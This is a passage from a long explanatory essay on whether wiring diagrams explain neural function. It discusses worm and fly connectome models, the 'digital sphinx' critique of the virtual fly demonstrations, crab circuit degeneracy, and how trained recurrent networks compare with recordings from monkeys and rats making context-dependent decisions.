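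The genes added for the experiment slowed the worms to about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their circuits may not have been working normally. Wrong assumptions in the simulation could also have lowered the fit. But the evidence about RID does not depend on the simulation, and it is hard to explain from the wiring.

### Adding measurements to the map

The same laboratory at Princeton University has since produced two results that seem at first to conflict. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) sorted the head neurons into 20 groups by wiring and into six by measured signals. The two groupings had an agreement score of 0.105, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The exception was the pharynx, which pumps food. Its neurons formed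 much the same group in both, and they have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. The best-connected neurons also differed between the wiring and signal maps, except for one pair involved in backward crawling.

*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* reports more encouraging results about the wiring. The researchers built a model in which neurons could affect each other directly only where the connectome has a connection, then fitted the connection strengths to recordings from the stimulation experiments. For worms left out of the fitting, the model's score was 92% of the score obtained by using one group of worms' responses to predict another's. Models with equally sparse but shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections beyond those in the connectome did not improve the predictions. The comparison with shuffled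 wiring is important because a model with enough freedom to fit the data might work even with the wrong animal's wiring, a possibility also raised by simulations that attach the worm's connectome to a fly's body.

The two results are compatible, because a signal that travels only along wires can still make the groups on the two maps look quite different if it passes through several neurons. The wiring seems to restrict the signals strongly, but researchers had to stimulate living worms to find the strengths.

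The fitted model is harder to reconcile with the evidence for peptides. Matthew Creamer, one of the model's developers, told The Transmitter that wireless signalling might be very important for particular connections even if it accounts for little of the total, and that differences between worms might hide some of it. The model may also predict some responses for the wrong reason. If it reproduces RID's effects, it must do so through a chain of synapses, but evidence from the mutant worms suggests that the signal travels another way. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, said that the causes remain hidden inside the model. He suggested testing the model on the worm's sensory system, where biologists understand some of the pathways well.

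### One rhythm from many settings

Fitting a model to activity is risky because many different models can fit the same activity. The best-known demonstration comes from the crab's stomach, where a cluster of 26 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the muscles. About a third of these neurons produce a steady cycle called the pyloric rhythm. As *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* explains, three electrically coupled cells act as a pacemaker. They fire a burst together and inhibit the other neurons. When the inhibition wears off, a neuron called LP fires, then a group called PY, and then the pacemaker starts again. Physiologists worked out the wiring in lobsters, which have the same core circuit as crabs, by recording inside the cells and removing cells from the circuit.

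Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, reduced this circuit to three model cells, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY. Seven inhibitory synapses connect the cells, and each cell has its own set of sodium, potassium and calcium currents. The researchers kept the wiring fixed and simulated more than 20 million versions with different synapse and current strengths. Widely different settings produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms. One reason is that when LP fires depends on both how strongly the pacemaker inhibits it and LP's own currents, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

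The result does not depend on those particular equations. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, published in 2026, describes simpler model circuits selected because they burst in the same order with similar timing. Seven of their 15 parameters still varied over more than 94% of the allowed range. In real animals, individual components of the same identified neuron also differ two- to six-fold from one animal to another, according to *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior*.

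The connections in these simulated circuits all have the same signs, unlike those in the two exclusive-or networks. Yet someone with the complete wiring diagram and a perfect recording of the rhythm still could not work out the strengths of the synapses and currents. The recording would rule out settings that produce the wrong rhythm, but a great many different settings produce the right one.

Disturbing the circuit narrows down which settings could be producing its rhythm. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* notes that circuits with the same normal rhythm break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, from 2025, tested 100 versions of the model that had different settings but similar rhythms. Changes in the synapses disturbed the rhythm less than changes in the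 cells' own currents did. If real crabs are like this, the exact values that matter most are those of the cells' own currents, which a connectome leaves out.

### Why averages can mislead

Biologists often combine measurements from many animals because they cannot measure everything in one. The combined result can be misleading even when every measurement is accurate. For example, if a rhythm were normal only when two conductances multiplied to 12, a crab with conductances of 2 and 6 and another with 6 and 2 would both have normal rhythms. Their averages are 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so a crab with the average conductances would have an abnormal rhythm. Modellers saw the same effect in a detailed simulation of a single neuron when they averaged the conductances of many versions that each fired one spike per burst, and the averaged neuron fired three.

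*Multiple models to capture the variability in biological neurons and networks* (2011) therefore recommends building a population of models that vary as the animals do. Like crabs, individual rats can produce the same behaviour through different internal solutions.

The worm atlas is also an average over many animals. Its worms were genetically identical, but the size, timing and even sign of a response could change between trials and between worms. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that averaged maps are useful for finding the general functions of groups of neurons but cannot explain changes in behaviour over seconds to minutes, partly because a worm can learn during a single trial. Still, Creamer's model predicted responses in worms that were not used to fit it, so the average must capture a good deal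 that worms share, though it is much less certain that it captures how any one worm's circuit works.

### How many neurons to record

If a wiring diagram does not determine what the neurons do, researchers need to know how much else to measure. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) examines this using pairs of simulated recurrent networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network represents the animal, and a "student" network has the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as gain, which is how strongly a neuron responds to a given input. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then compared the activity of the remaining neurons in the two networks.

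Two neurons are enough to illustrate the idea. Neuron 1 receives an outside input of 1 and excites neuron 2 with a weight of 2, while neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 with a weight of −0.5. Each neuron multiplies its total input by its gain, g, so their steady activities satisfy

x₁ = g₁ × (1 − 0.5x₂)

x₂ = g₂ × 2x₁

With both gains at 1, neuron 1 settles at 0.5 and neuron 2 at 1. If g₂ is 0.5 instead, both settle at about 0.67. Predicting the activity therefore requires knowing the gains as well as the wiring. But if a researcher knew the wiring and that g₁ was 1, and recorded 0.5 from neuron 1, they could use the first equation to calculate that neuron 2 was at 1 without recording from it. They could not do this without knowing the weight of −0.5.

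In the networks that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied, training had to find all the student network's unknown properties together. Two of the teacher networks used fly connectomes, one for a circuit that controls movement in larvae and one for the adult's sense of direction. With the connectome, recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to infer the activity of the others well above chance, but the inference failed without it.

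The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly how many independent patterns combine to produce it), not on the number of neurons. In an idealised case where the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of three known patterns, recording three well-chosen neurons would show how strong each pattern is, and therefore what the other 997 are doing. Three would also be enough for 100,000 neurons. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most useful to record next. Sparse wiring may help too. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) shows that predicting function from connectivity is more likely to succeed when neurons have few connections.

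These results support the view that the worm is hard to explain because researchers lack measurements, not because of any barrier in principle. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) argue for this view in detail in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*. They write that "data was the limiting factor all along" and point to OpenWorm, an earlier project to simulate the worm, which had fairly solid information about the animal's muscles and the physics of its swimming but very little about how its neurons affect one another.

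One proposal is to stimulate random sets of neurons in a very large number of worms and train a model of how each neuron responds to its inputs. This would take an estimated 900,000 seconds (250 hours) of recording, which could mean ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. One automated microscope could handle about 50,000 worms a year. In the proposal's simulation of a 100-neuron network, stimulating the neurons improved predictions far more than recording for longer did.

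The plan looks feasible for the worm, but that estimate depends on how complicated the worm's neurons are, and Haspel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows. Testing every combination of three neurons would take more than 4.5 million experiments, so researchers would have to test a sample and use the model to predict the rest. The student networks also had an advantage that worm researchers lack, because their wiring matched the teacher's exactly and the teacher sent no signals outside it. Haspel and colleagues think that measuring responses directly is infeasible for human cortical neurons, which have around 10,000 inputs each. They hope to learn from the worm how to predict a neuron's function from a connectome that also records the neuron's key molecules.

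Even a perfect simulation of the worm would not by itself meet the requirement that an explanation be much shorter than the system. Haspel and colleagues see prediction as a first step, after which researchers would experiment on the simulation to find out how it works.

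## The fruit fly: from taste to movement

A hungry fruit fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a jointed mouthpart, to eat. The fly's brain has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system. Even so, researchers have used the brain's wiring diagram to predict which neurons carry the signal from taste to muscle, and most of the predictions they tested were right.

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of one female fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a simulation from a release of this map with 127,400 checked neurons, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). They focused on feeding because the taste neurons' endings and the motor neurons of the proboscis are both inside the brain. The motor neurons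 of the legs are in the ventral nerve cord (the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord), which the map does not include.

### One rule for every neuron

Each simulated neuron follows the same rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the combined input from other neurons. By the first equation, the voltage moves towards V₀ + g with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, so without input it leaks back to rest. By the second, each input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, returns to −52 and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike then changes g in every neuron it reaches by

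w = ± 0.275 millivolts × number of synapses

with a plus sign if the firing neuron is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory.

For example, a spike that arrives through 100 excitatory synapses raises g by 27.5 millivolts. Because this input fades quickly and the voltage responds slowly, the voltage rises by only 4.3 millivolts, short of the 7 millivolts the receiving neuron needs to fire. Two such spikes arriving together raise the voltage by 8.7 millivolts, so the neuron fires. If an inhibitory neuron with 60 synapses onto the receiving neuron fires at the same moment, the voltage rises by only 6.1 millivolts and the receiving neuron does not fire.

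The number of synapses comes from the map, and the sign comes from a program that predicts each neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images. Shiu and colleagues took the other constants from earlier work on flies, except for the 0.275 millivolts, their one free parameter. They chose this value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9's response to sugar therefore cannot count as a prediction, but the researchers did not build in which neurons would carry the signal.

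### From sugar to MN9

MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, so an experimenter can tell when MN9 is active by watching the fly. In the simulation, activity spread from sugar-sensing neurons at the tip of the proboscis to the brain's main taste region, and from there through several layers of neurons to MN9. The number of neurons that responded rose from 45 when the sugar neurons fired 10 times a second to 455 when they fired 200 times a second.

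Many of those neurons may have nothing to do with extending the proboscis, since the taste of sugar also affects walking, egg-laying and memory. To find the ones that matter for feeding, the researchers activated each of the 200 most responsive neurons alone in the simulation and checked whether MN9 fired. They then activated the sugar neurons while silencing each of the 200 in turn. Forty-seven of the neurons could make MN9 fire, and for 14 of these, silencing the neuron cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth. Silencing had the most effect when the sugar signal was weak, which suggests that a strong signal can reach the muscle by several routes.

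The researchers also shuffled the connection weights, keeping their overall distribution. Sugar neurons firing at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every simulation with the real weights but in only one of 100 with shuffled ones. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the real weights, because the researchers had tuned their constant on them. Tests on living flies give better evidence.

### Checking the predictions in flies

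Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and, when stimulated, make a fly extend its proboscis. In the simulation, all ten responded to sugar and eight activated MN9. The simulation was less accurate at predicting the effects of silencing neurons. Real flies need five of the ten types for a normal response to sugar, but in the simulation only three of those five reduced MN9's firing by a fifth or more when silenced.

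For a broader test, the researchers identified 106 types of neuron in the feeding region and bred flies in which red light activated one type at a time. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire. Activating ten of those made flies lift the rostrum, as did activating four of the other 95. The model thus identified ten of the 14 types that made flies lift the rostrum, with only one false positive. That is more impressive than its overall accuracy of 95% (101 of 106 types), because answering "no" every time would have been correct for 92 types.

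Some predictions were new to biologists. One group of taste neurons, which carry a receptor called Ir94e, respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to it. In the simulation, however, these neurons inhibited MN9. When the researchers activated them with light, flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. The model also correctly predicted that these neurons would not block the response to strong sugar, but that neurons for bitter tastes would.

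Another prediction concerned grooming, in which a fly brushes its antennae when dust disturbs them. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae can trigger this, and both connect directly to an interneuron called aBN1, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, although the direct connections suggest that both would. Calcium imaging in flies confirmed the prediction. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the simulation allowed the second group to activate aBN1, but nobody had yet tried this in a fly. If this works in a fly, the simulation will have led to a short explanation that people can use without running the simulation again.

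Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the screen of 106 types, where most answers were "no", 84% agreed.

These results contrast with those from the worm, where a simulation based on synapse counts and estimated signs predicted responses worse than guessing the average. But the two simulations were tested differently. The worm researchers tested how strongly each neuron would respond to each other neuron, across thousands of pairs. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a neuron would respond at all, or whether a response would rise or fall, in two well-studied circuits close to the senses and the muscles. They warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Wiring may be a good guide to which neurons take part in a behaviour, but not to how strongly they respond.

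### Phantom and Usnea

Stimulating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it had no such effect in the simulation. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits a neuron called Roundup, which excites the motor neuron MN9. Shiu and colleagues speculate that Scapula is normally active in a fly, so Phantom can quiet it and release Roundup from inhibition. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Scapula has no activity for Phantom to suppress. This limitation affects every circuit that works by lifting inhibition, whether or not it explains the Phantom result.

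Activating Usnea neurons makes a real fly extend its proboscis, and silencing them weakens its response to sugar. In the simulation, neither change had these effects. The researchers suspected that Usnea releases a neuropeptide, so in that cell type alone they reduced the activity of *Amontillado*, a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Giving the simulated neurons some resting activity might fix the error with Phantom, but Usnea's signal probably depends on chemistry that the wiring diagram doesn't include.

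The model's results also depend on which connections excite and which inhibit. The researchers assumed that glutamate inhibits, though in flies it can do either. When they made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed MN9, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. The model also leaves out hunger, which changes how the taste neurons respond in a real fly.

### Using a task to fill in what the map omits

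Lappalainen and colleagues used the function of the fly's visual system as a second source of evidence to fill in some of what the map omits. They built a recurrent network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with connections taken from the fly's motion pathways. They did not know how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of one synapse between each pair of types. They set these 734 unknown values by training the network to estimate motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity.

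The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and examined the ten that did the task best. Some visual neurons respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. The median prediction across the ten versions was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference had been established by experiment. The model also identified the T4 and T5 neurons, which are known to be the first in the pathway to respond to motion in a particular direction. Overall, the predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

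Accurate predictions required both the real wiring and training on the task. A network with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but it predicted direction poorly. A trained network with only a rough map of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly. Even with both the wiring and the task, different training runs ended with different values for the unknown numbers. The researchers treat agreement between these versions of the network as a measure of confidence in each prediction.

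This method works only when researchers can name the task. For motion vision, they had decades of experiments to guide them. It is much less obvious what single task to set for the whole brain of an animal that feeds, fights, courts and finds its way home.

### A map that includes the nerve cord

To trace the pathways behind most of a fly's movements from the brain to the muscles, researchers need a map of the brain and nerve cord of the same animal. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) published such a map of a female fly, with about 156,000 neurons. Correcting it took 155 proofreaders about three and a half years. The researchers also identified the muscles, sense organs or internal organs that many of the neurons serve.

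To estimate how much each neuron could influence every other, they then calculated how much of a steady signal entering one neuron would reach the rest. They weighted each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses. The strongest influences on motor neurons and on the neurons that control glands and internal organs usually came from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. The muscles of the pharynx, for example, receive their strongest influence from sensory neurons in the pharynx. When the muscles contract, they change what those sensory neurons detect, which affects the muscles again.

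Longer connections link these local loops. Neurons in the crop, where the fly stores food, can also influence the pharynx, perhaps to slow feeding as the crop fills. Another loop may help a fly land. A neuron descending from the brain is positioned to straighten the legs as a surface approaches. A neuron ascending from the nerve cord receives signals from the legs and can inhibit the descending one, which might stop the legs from straightening further once they touch the surface.

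Bates and colleagues contrast this arrangement with the traditional view, in which a central part of the brain receives sensations, chooses an action and sends a command to the body. The fly has 1,316 descending neurons, more than the 1,031 neurons the researchers counted that control muscles, glands and internal organs. A few might be enough if descending neurons only carried commands. Another 1,849 neurons run from the cord to the brain. Brain regions for navigation and for learning about smells have little influence on most of these output neurons. The researchers suggest that these regions supervise some of the loops, and that many actions do not need their supervision.

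On this view, the path from sugar to MN9 is part of a loop. Extending the proboscis brings it into contact with more food and changes what the fly tastes, and other loops act on the same muscles at the same time. There may therefore be no single chain of neurons that explains why a fly moved. An explanation would need to include which loops were active, how they affected one another and what the body was doing. It could still be short if each loop worked fairly independently.

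The evidence so far comes from anatomy. The influence scores have no sign, so a route that excites a muscle and a route that inhibits it can receive the same score. Proofreaders had also identified the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the detected synapses. Bates and colleagues write that the scores cannot replace experiments.

### A simulated brain in a virtual body

A simulation of such loops needs a body, because the animal's movement has to change what it senses. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating, beside a display of flickering neurons. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm on social media that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. The post and video received millions of views.

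Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes what the company had built. It combined the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of the fly's body with 87 joints. Philip Shiu himself was on the team. The program repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, activate matching sensory neurons.
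2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few output neurons and converts their activity into simple commands. One neuron sets the forward speed, two others control turning, another type triggers grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Separate controllers, not the brain model, turn a command such as "forward" into movements of the joints in the six legs. Other researchers had trained these controllers to imitate real flies, and Eon modified them slightly. Eon compares the brain model's few output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. In a real fly, circuits in the nerve cord do much of the conversion from command to movement, but the simulation did not include them.

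Eon acknowledged other limits. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. The activity in the visual model was "decorative", meaning it had little effect on what the fly did. The simulated fly had only a handful of behaviours and almost no learning, hormones or internal states such as hunger. Eon wrote that nobody should yet take the results as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

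The main objection was that the body could hide the brain model's mistakes. If the walking controller can turn almost any "forward" signal into a normal step, normal steps are not evidence that the signal was right. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argued that even a random signal could produce what looks like fly behaviour in such a body. It added that the neural activity shown in the video came from the visual model, which did not steer the fly. In its view, anyone claiming to have emulated a brain has to compare the model's activity with activity in a real brain.

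Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, made a similar point in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model was better than a random network. Shiu largely agreed that the model was not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a "digital twin or an embodied model".

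The original brain model had passed tests it could have failed, because flies might not have moved when the researchers switched on the light. The video added no such test. A program with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if touching sugar, otherwise walk towards food) could have produced much the same scene with the same body.

### The digital sphinx

About two weeks later, Brunton and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, illustrated the objection by giving a virtual fly the simulated brain of a worm. They simulated the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, basing connection strengths on synapse counts and signs on each neuron's transmitter. The fly had 148 sensors that measured the positions and movements of its body and legs. They connected these sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons normally detect, and kept the connections fixed.

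They trained an artificial network, the decoder, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators that turn the fly's leg joints. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the decoder when the legs moved like those of real walking flies. They did not train the worm's neurons or synapses.

The fly walked realistically, with natural joint movements and coordination between its legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly controls its legs with more motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we learn nothing about either animal from the result.

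A little trigonometry shows how a decoder can manage this. As the legs step, their sensors drive the worm's neurons in a repeating cycle. Suppose one worm neuron's activity follows sin θ, where θ runs from 0° to 360° over each step, and another's follows cos θ. If a joint needs a force that follows sin(θ + 60°), the decoder can produce it as

0.5 × sin θ + 0.87 × cos θ

To give a joint a different timing, the decoder only has to change two multipliers. It could drive all 42 joints from two neurons if each force followed a simple wave. Real forces have more complicated shapes, but the decoder also has more neurons and can combine them in more complicated ways. The worm's wiring only has to supply signals that peak at different times, and many networks would do that.

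Training can make a connectome irrelevant in other ways. In September 2026, after the release of a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, people posted videos of simulated fly brains playing games such as Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. The Beat Saber player had learned one song and made little use of its visual input. Other people had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or altered the connectome's own weights. Mineault concluded that getting an intact connectome to run a full loop from sensation to movement is an unsolved research problem.

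### Testing whether the wiring matters

The obvious control is to replace the connectome with a randomly wired network and repeat the training. If the fly walks just as well, its walking is not evidence that the real wiring matters. In The Transmitter, Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the sphinx, recommended this control to other modellers. Brunton and colleagues asserted that a random network would do as well as the worm's, but they did not report trying one, and a reviewer asked them to.

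The omission matters because only a comparison with other networks could show whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. The wiring might have helped. Two other reviewers pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically and that rhythmic circuits also drive walking in flies, so the decoder could have been using a real rhythm from the worm. Even then, we would learn little from the walking about how a fly produces its own rhythm.

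In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for the fly's leg circuits. They took about 10,000 neurons from each of two wiring maps of male flies, set the connection strengths by synapse count and trained nothing. They then activated two descending neurons that start a fly walking and recorded the simulated leg motor neurons. For each map, they also made 30 rewired networks. Some kept only the total number of connections, while others kept much more of the real structure. They used the same search to find the best overall settings for every network.

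Rhythm was common among the rewired networks. In one map, nine of the 30 were at least as rhythmic as the real network, and in the other, 14 were. The real networks stood out more in how they coordinated opposing muscles. To bend and straighten a joint, the muscle on one side has to be active while its opponent rests. The researchers scored this by taking the correlation between the two muscles' motor neurons and reversing its sign, so perfect alternation would score 1 and acting together would score below 0. Averaged over 20 pairs of muscle groups, the real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17. No rewired network in the main comparison scored above 0.14 for the first map or 0.08 for the second.

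Guan and colleagues traced the difference to a pattern that the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago. Neurons that excite one muscle tend to inhibit the opposing muscle through other neurons. When they swapped connections between the motor neurons of opposing muscles, the alternation disappeared, although the muscles' neurons stayed active. Swapping connections among neurons serving the same muscle group left most of the alternation intact. A single sentence about opposing muscles therefore describes an important feature of a network with hundreds of thousands of connections and correctly predicts the effect of changing them.

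So far, that explanation applies only to the model. The simulation had no body and no feedback from the legs, and it treated glutamate as inhibitory. In earlier, shorter simulations, making glutamate excitatory removed the real wiring's advantage over some of the rewired networks. Nobody had yet compared the predicted timing of opposing muscles with recordings from walking flies.

The same control is also useful when researchers train the network. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used a fly's connectome as the structure of a trained controller and found that it learned to move a virtual fly from less experience than the alternatives they tried. But Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the apparent advantages of connectomes in trained networks largely disappeared in comparisons with rewired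 networks that kept each neuron's number of connections. An advantage over other designs could therefore come mostly from how many connections each neuron has, rather than which neurons it connects to.

Brunton and colleagues still think virtual animals could become informative if researchers connected the simulated neurons to the right muscles and sense organs, made the muscles and skeleton more realistic, and used the models to make testable predictions. One reviewer asked whether, even with a fly's brain in the model and its senses wired correctly, the researchers could have told from the trained model alone if it was informative. Realistic walking would not have been enough evidence. They would have had to compare the model's neurons with a real fly's, or silence the same neurons in both and see whether the two flies stumbled in the same way.

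## Monkeys, rats and mice making a choice

A fly that tastes sugar usually extends its proboscis. A monkey may need to respond to a given sight in different ways, depending on its goal. Neuroscientists study this flexibility with tasks in which a cue indicates which part of a stimulus the animal should base its response on.

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques to watch a cloud of moving red and green dots. Some of the dots drifted together to the left or right, and there were more dots of one colour than the other. A cue told the monkey whether to judge the motion or the colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. For example, if most dots were green, the drift was to the left and the green target was on the right, the correct answer was left when judging motion and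 right when judging colour. Both monkeys learned to rely on the relevant feature and largely ignore the other.

The standard explanation was early selection, in which the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the area that makes the decision. To test this, the researchers recorded neural activity in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps choose and carry out eye movements.

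### From mixed neurons to a path

Recordings from single neurons did not clearly answer the question, because a typical neuron's firing depended on the upcoming choice, the context, the motion and the colour all at once. The neurons did not fall into distinct types, and almost every combination of the four factors appeared among them, much as Robinson had found in the brainstem.

Combining neurons can cancel the unwanted parts of their signals, as with the eye-movement commands. If one neuron's firing rate changes by C + M and another's by C − M, where C stands for the choice and M for the motion, the sum of the two changes depends only on the choice and their difference only on the motion.

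Mante and colleagues applied this idea to 1,402 recordings, 388 of them from single neurons and the rest from small groups. They treated each of a monkey's recordings as one coordinate, so a trial became a path through a space with hundreds of dimensions. They kept the 12 patterns that captured the most variation, then used regression to find four directions within them, one each for choice, motion, colour and context. They made most of the recordings on different days, so each path is an average pieced together from many trials.

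While the dots were on the screen, the path moved steadily along the choice direction, towards opposite ends for the two targets. It also bulged out along the motion and colour directions, further for stronger signals, and returned by the time the dots disappeared. The irrelevant feature produced nearly as large a bulge as the relevant one. Strong motion that the monkey was ignoring pushed the activity further than moderate motion that it was using, but only the moderate motion had much effect on its choice.

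Early selection does not predict this. The four directions also stayed nearly the same in both contexts, so the brain did not seem to line up the relevant feature with the choice direction. The exception was colour in the second monkey, where the recordings neither supported nor excluded early selection.

### Taking a trained network apart

To find out how the same input could affect the choice in one context but not in the other, the researchers trained a recurrent network on the same problem. Its units received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and two inputs indicating the context. The network was trained to make a weighted sum of the units' activity end at +1 for one choice and −1 for the other. The researchers did not specify how it should do this or train it on the monkeys' recordings, but its activity followed paths similar to those in the recordings. Unlike the monkeys'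 bulges, the network's lasted as long as the input did.

The researchers could examine every connection in the network. If r is the list of all the units' activities and u the inputs, the network follows a rule of the form

dr/dt = F(r, u)

They first looked for fixed points, which are states where F is zero when the sensory inputs are off, so the activity stays where it is. Close to a fixed point, a small displacement δ follows a much simpler linear equation:

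dδ/dt = Mδ

The matrix M describes how a slight change in each unit affects every other unit. The trained network had many fixed points, lying close to two lines, one for each context. If ρ is the direction of a line, then Mρ = 0, so activity displaced along the line does not change, while a displacement in any other direction dies away. A line like this is called a line attractor and can store a running total. Theorists had already proposed one for the integrator that holds the eyes still. In the trained network, the position along the line represented the evidence accumulated so far, and each end was a stable state for one of the choices.

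The selection vector s satisfies sM = 0 and is scaled so that s · ρ = 1. Because sM = 0, the quantity s · δ stays constant while the activity falls back to the line. A brief input i therefore moves the activity along the line by a total of s · i.

Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it. A pulse of motion evidence adds 1 to both x and y, and a pulse of colour evidence adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y. Afterwards the activity follows

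motion context: dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −y

colour context: dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = −y

In the motion context x + y stays constant, so s = (1, 1). In the colour context x − y stays constant, so s = (1, −1).

| Context | Pulse | (x, y) just after the pulse | (x, y) after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Motion | Colour | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Colour | Motion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
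| Colour | Colour | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

Every pulse first moves the activity one step along the line. The recurrent connections then double the effect of a relevant pulse and cancel the effect of an irrelevant one. In the motion context, three motion pulses favouring one target and one favouring the other would leave x at 4, no matter how many colour pulses arrived.

The trained network did much the same with many more units. Its weights were the same in both contexts, but the context input shifted the activity to a different region. The units responded differently to small changes there, so M was different.

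This very short explanation of a large network predicts how the network will respond to new pulses. The evidence that it also applies to monkeys was the similarity between the paths. In a 2013 talk, William Newsome, one of the researchers, said the question was now whether the brain really works this way, "because we don't know" (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, 2013).

### Rats with different mechanisms

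Two other members of the team, Valerio Mante and David Sussillo, later helped to show how many other mechanisms could produce the same paths. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, started from the result that a pulse moves the activity by s · i. For a feature to count more when it is relevant, s · i must be larger in that context. The difference between contexts is

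Δ(s · i) = (average s) · Δi + Δs · (average i)

where Δ means the value in the relevant context minus the value in the irrelevant one. The brain can therefore change the selection vector, the input, or both. A change in the input can itself be along the line or at right angles to it. The table shows the three pure cases for a motion pulse, using the same two numbers as before. Each cell gives the motion context first and the colour context second.

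| What changes | Pulse | Selection vector | x just after the pulse | x after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1, 1); (1, 1) | (1, 1); (1, −1) | 1; 1 | 2; 0 |
| Input, at right angles to the line | (1, 1); (1, −1) | (1, 1); (1, 1) | 1; 1 | 2; 0 |
| Input, along the line | (1, 1); (−1, 1) | (1, 1); (1, 1) | 1; −1 | 2; 0 |

All three mechanisms solve the task. Pagan and colleagues found a way to build recurrent networks with any mixture of them, and networks across the whole range produced paths like those recorded in monkeys. When they instead trained 1,000 networks in the usual way, most relied mainly on changes in the selection vector. The 2013 network was thus typical of networks trained this way, but its resemblance to the monkey recordings was no reason to prefer its mechanism over the others.

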